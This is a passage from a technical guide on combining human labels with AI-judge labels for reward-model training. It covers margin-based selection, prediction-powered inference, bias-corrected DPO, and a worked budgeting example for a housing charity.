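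In a separate test on dialogue that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, choosing the pairs well helped little unless the team also repeated the human labels and removed doubtful pairs. Five rounds of selected human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with both steps, but only to 75.8% with neither. This supports the explanation that a few human labels have little effect when far more faulty ones stay in the training data. With no human labels, accuracy ended at 75.7%, about what Song and colleagues' work would suggest for a model that trains on its own judgements.

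These experiments probably overstate how much a few real annotators could achieve. Xu and colleagues took the labels for the selected pairs from existing human datasets rather than collecting new ones. They first trained a reward model on those datasets and reversed the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The corrected labels therefore follow a pattern that a reward model can learn, and they contain fewer mistakes than annotators would make on difficult pairs. The advantage over random selection is more convincing because both methods used the same corrected labels.

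Companies can also route other kinds of labels. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for an online retailer that estimates whether a model can label an item directly, needs to reason first, or is unreliable either way. People label the last group. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes getting more from human labels by including up to eight human-labelled pairs in the judge's prompt, along with the annotators' guidelines.

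Selection by margin misses errors that the judge makes consistently. If a judge consistently prefers longer responses, the reward model learns that preference and gives those pairs large positive margins. The pipeline then keeps the wrong labels, and people rarely see them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, but this check would reveal only a serious mismatch.

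### Correcting a judge with a random sample

People have to label randomly chosen pairs to find the errors that a judge makes confidently. A fairly small random sample can then correct a much larger set of model labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this.

Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 letters and accepts 80% of them. Lawyers read another 200 letters chosen at random and accept 66%, while the model accepts 78% of the same 200. The model's acceptance rate on these letters is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 80 − 12 = 68%.

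The judge's labels also make the estimate more precise. The lawyers' 200 labels alone give a margin of about 6.6 points. If the judge and the lawyers disagree on 32 of the 200 letters, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5.3 points, as good as 300 lawyers' labels without a judge. But if they disagree on 60 letters, the margin grows to 7.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the judge counts. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), slightly simplified, the estimate is

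λ × (judge's average on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the small set.

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the idea to training. They first explain why mixing human labels with a judge's doesn't remove the judge's bias. Suppose people choose the longer of two summaries 50% of the time and a judge chooses it 70% of the time. If people supply 20% of the labels and the judge supplies the rest, the longer summary wins 66% of the time, so four-fifths of the bias remains.

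Their version of DPO instead subtracts an estimate of the bias from the loss:

corrected loss = A − (B − C).

A is the loss on the large set with the judge's labels. B is the loss on the small set with the judge's labels, and C is the loss on the small set with human labels. If the two sets contain similar pairs, A and B cancel on average, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given. When the pairs come from different models, the method gives more weight to pairs in the small set that resemble those in the large set.

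To test it on summaries, the team used a small judge that they deliberately made favour longer summaries. The judge agreed with the trusted labels on only 63.1% of pairs. The table shows the trained model's win rate against reference summaries, with margins of 1.1 or 1.2 points.

| Share of trusted labels | Mixed with the judge's labels | Used to correct the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.10 | 69.50 |
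| 10% | 67.87 | 73.35 |
| 20% | 71.81 | 74.59 |
| 30% | 72.49 | 76.25 |

Correcting the judge with 10% trusted labels worked about as well as mixing in 30%. Training on trusted labels alone gave 81.56, so the correction recovered only part of the loss.

Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels in this test and graded the summaries in the table, with no people involved. When a GPT model graded them instead, correction still won at every share, but by only 0.4 points at 5% and by about 2 points at the others. The team also created the judge's bias on purpose, and real judges may err in less regular ways. The experiment is good evidence that the correction beats simple mixing when a judge has a strong, consistent bias, but weaker evidence of how many human labels a real project would need.

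The hard cases that people label for training can't also serve as the sample for this correction. Developers choose those cases because the judge is likely to get them wrong, so they would make the judge look less accurate than it is. A developer who wants both the training data and the correction has to pay for two sets of labels.

### Setting a budget

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

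1. Collect a random sample of real inputs and have at least two competent people label each one independently. Keep these labels out of training.
2. Measure how often the people agree with each other and with the judge, both overall and for each important category. If the people rarely agree, rewrite the instructions before buying more labels.
3. Make a small synthetic dataset, train on it, and test the result on the human labels. Repeat with two, four and eight times as much data.
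4. Plot the improvement per dollar. Where the curve flattens, stop buying synthetic labels of the same kind.
5. Spend a modest amount on human labels for the cases that are going wrong, and the same amount on random cases. Continue with whichever gives the larger improvement per dollar.
6. Finish with a blind comparison in which people judge the trained model's output.

In this invented example, a housing charity has $20,000 to train a model that answers tenants' emails. An adviser charges $8 to compare two replies, and a synthetic preference pair costs 2 cents.

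The charity begins with 300 random emails, each with two possible replies. Two advisers label every pair, which costs $4,800. They agree with each other 82% of the time. The judge's labels match theirs 74% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the 60 emails about eviction notices.

The charity then trains reward models on growing amounts of synthetic data and counts how often each one picks the reply an adviser chose.

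| Total spent on synthetic pairs | Accuracy | Gain per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% (guessing) | |
| $100 | 66% | 16 points |
| $200 | 70% | 4 points |
| $400 | 72% | 1 point |
| $800 | 72% | 0 points |

The curve is flat after $400, and accuracy on eviction notices is still 55%. The charity spends $4,000 on 500 adviser labels for new pairs about evictions and another $4,000 on 500 random pairs. It trains one reward model with each set, giving the human labels extra weight. The random pairs raise overall accuracy to 73%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 300 and could be luck. The eviction pairs raise it to 77%, and 12 of the 15 additional correct answers are about evictions.

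The charity has now spent $13,600. It uses the better reward model to train the assistant, then pays advisers $1,600 for a blind comparison of 200 replies from before and after training. That leaves $4,800. If the advisers prefer the new replies except when a tenant is also behind on rent, the charity can spend the rest on labels for emails from such tenants.
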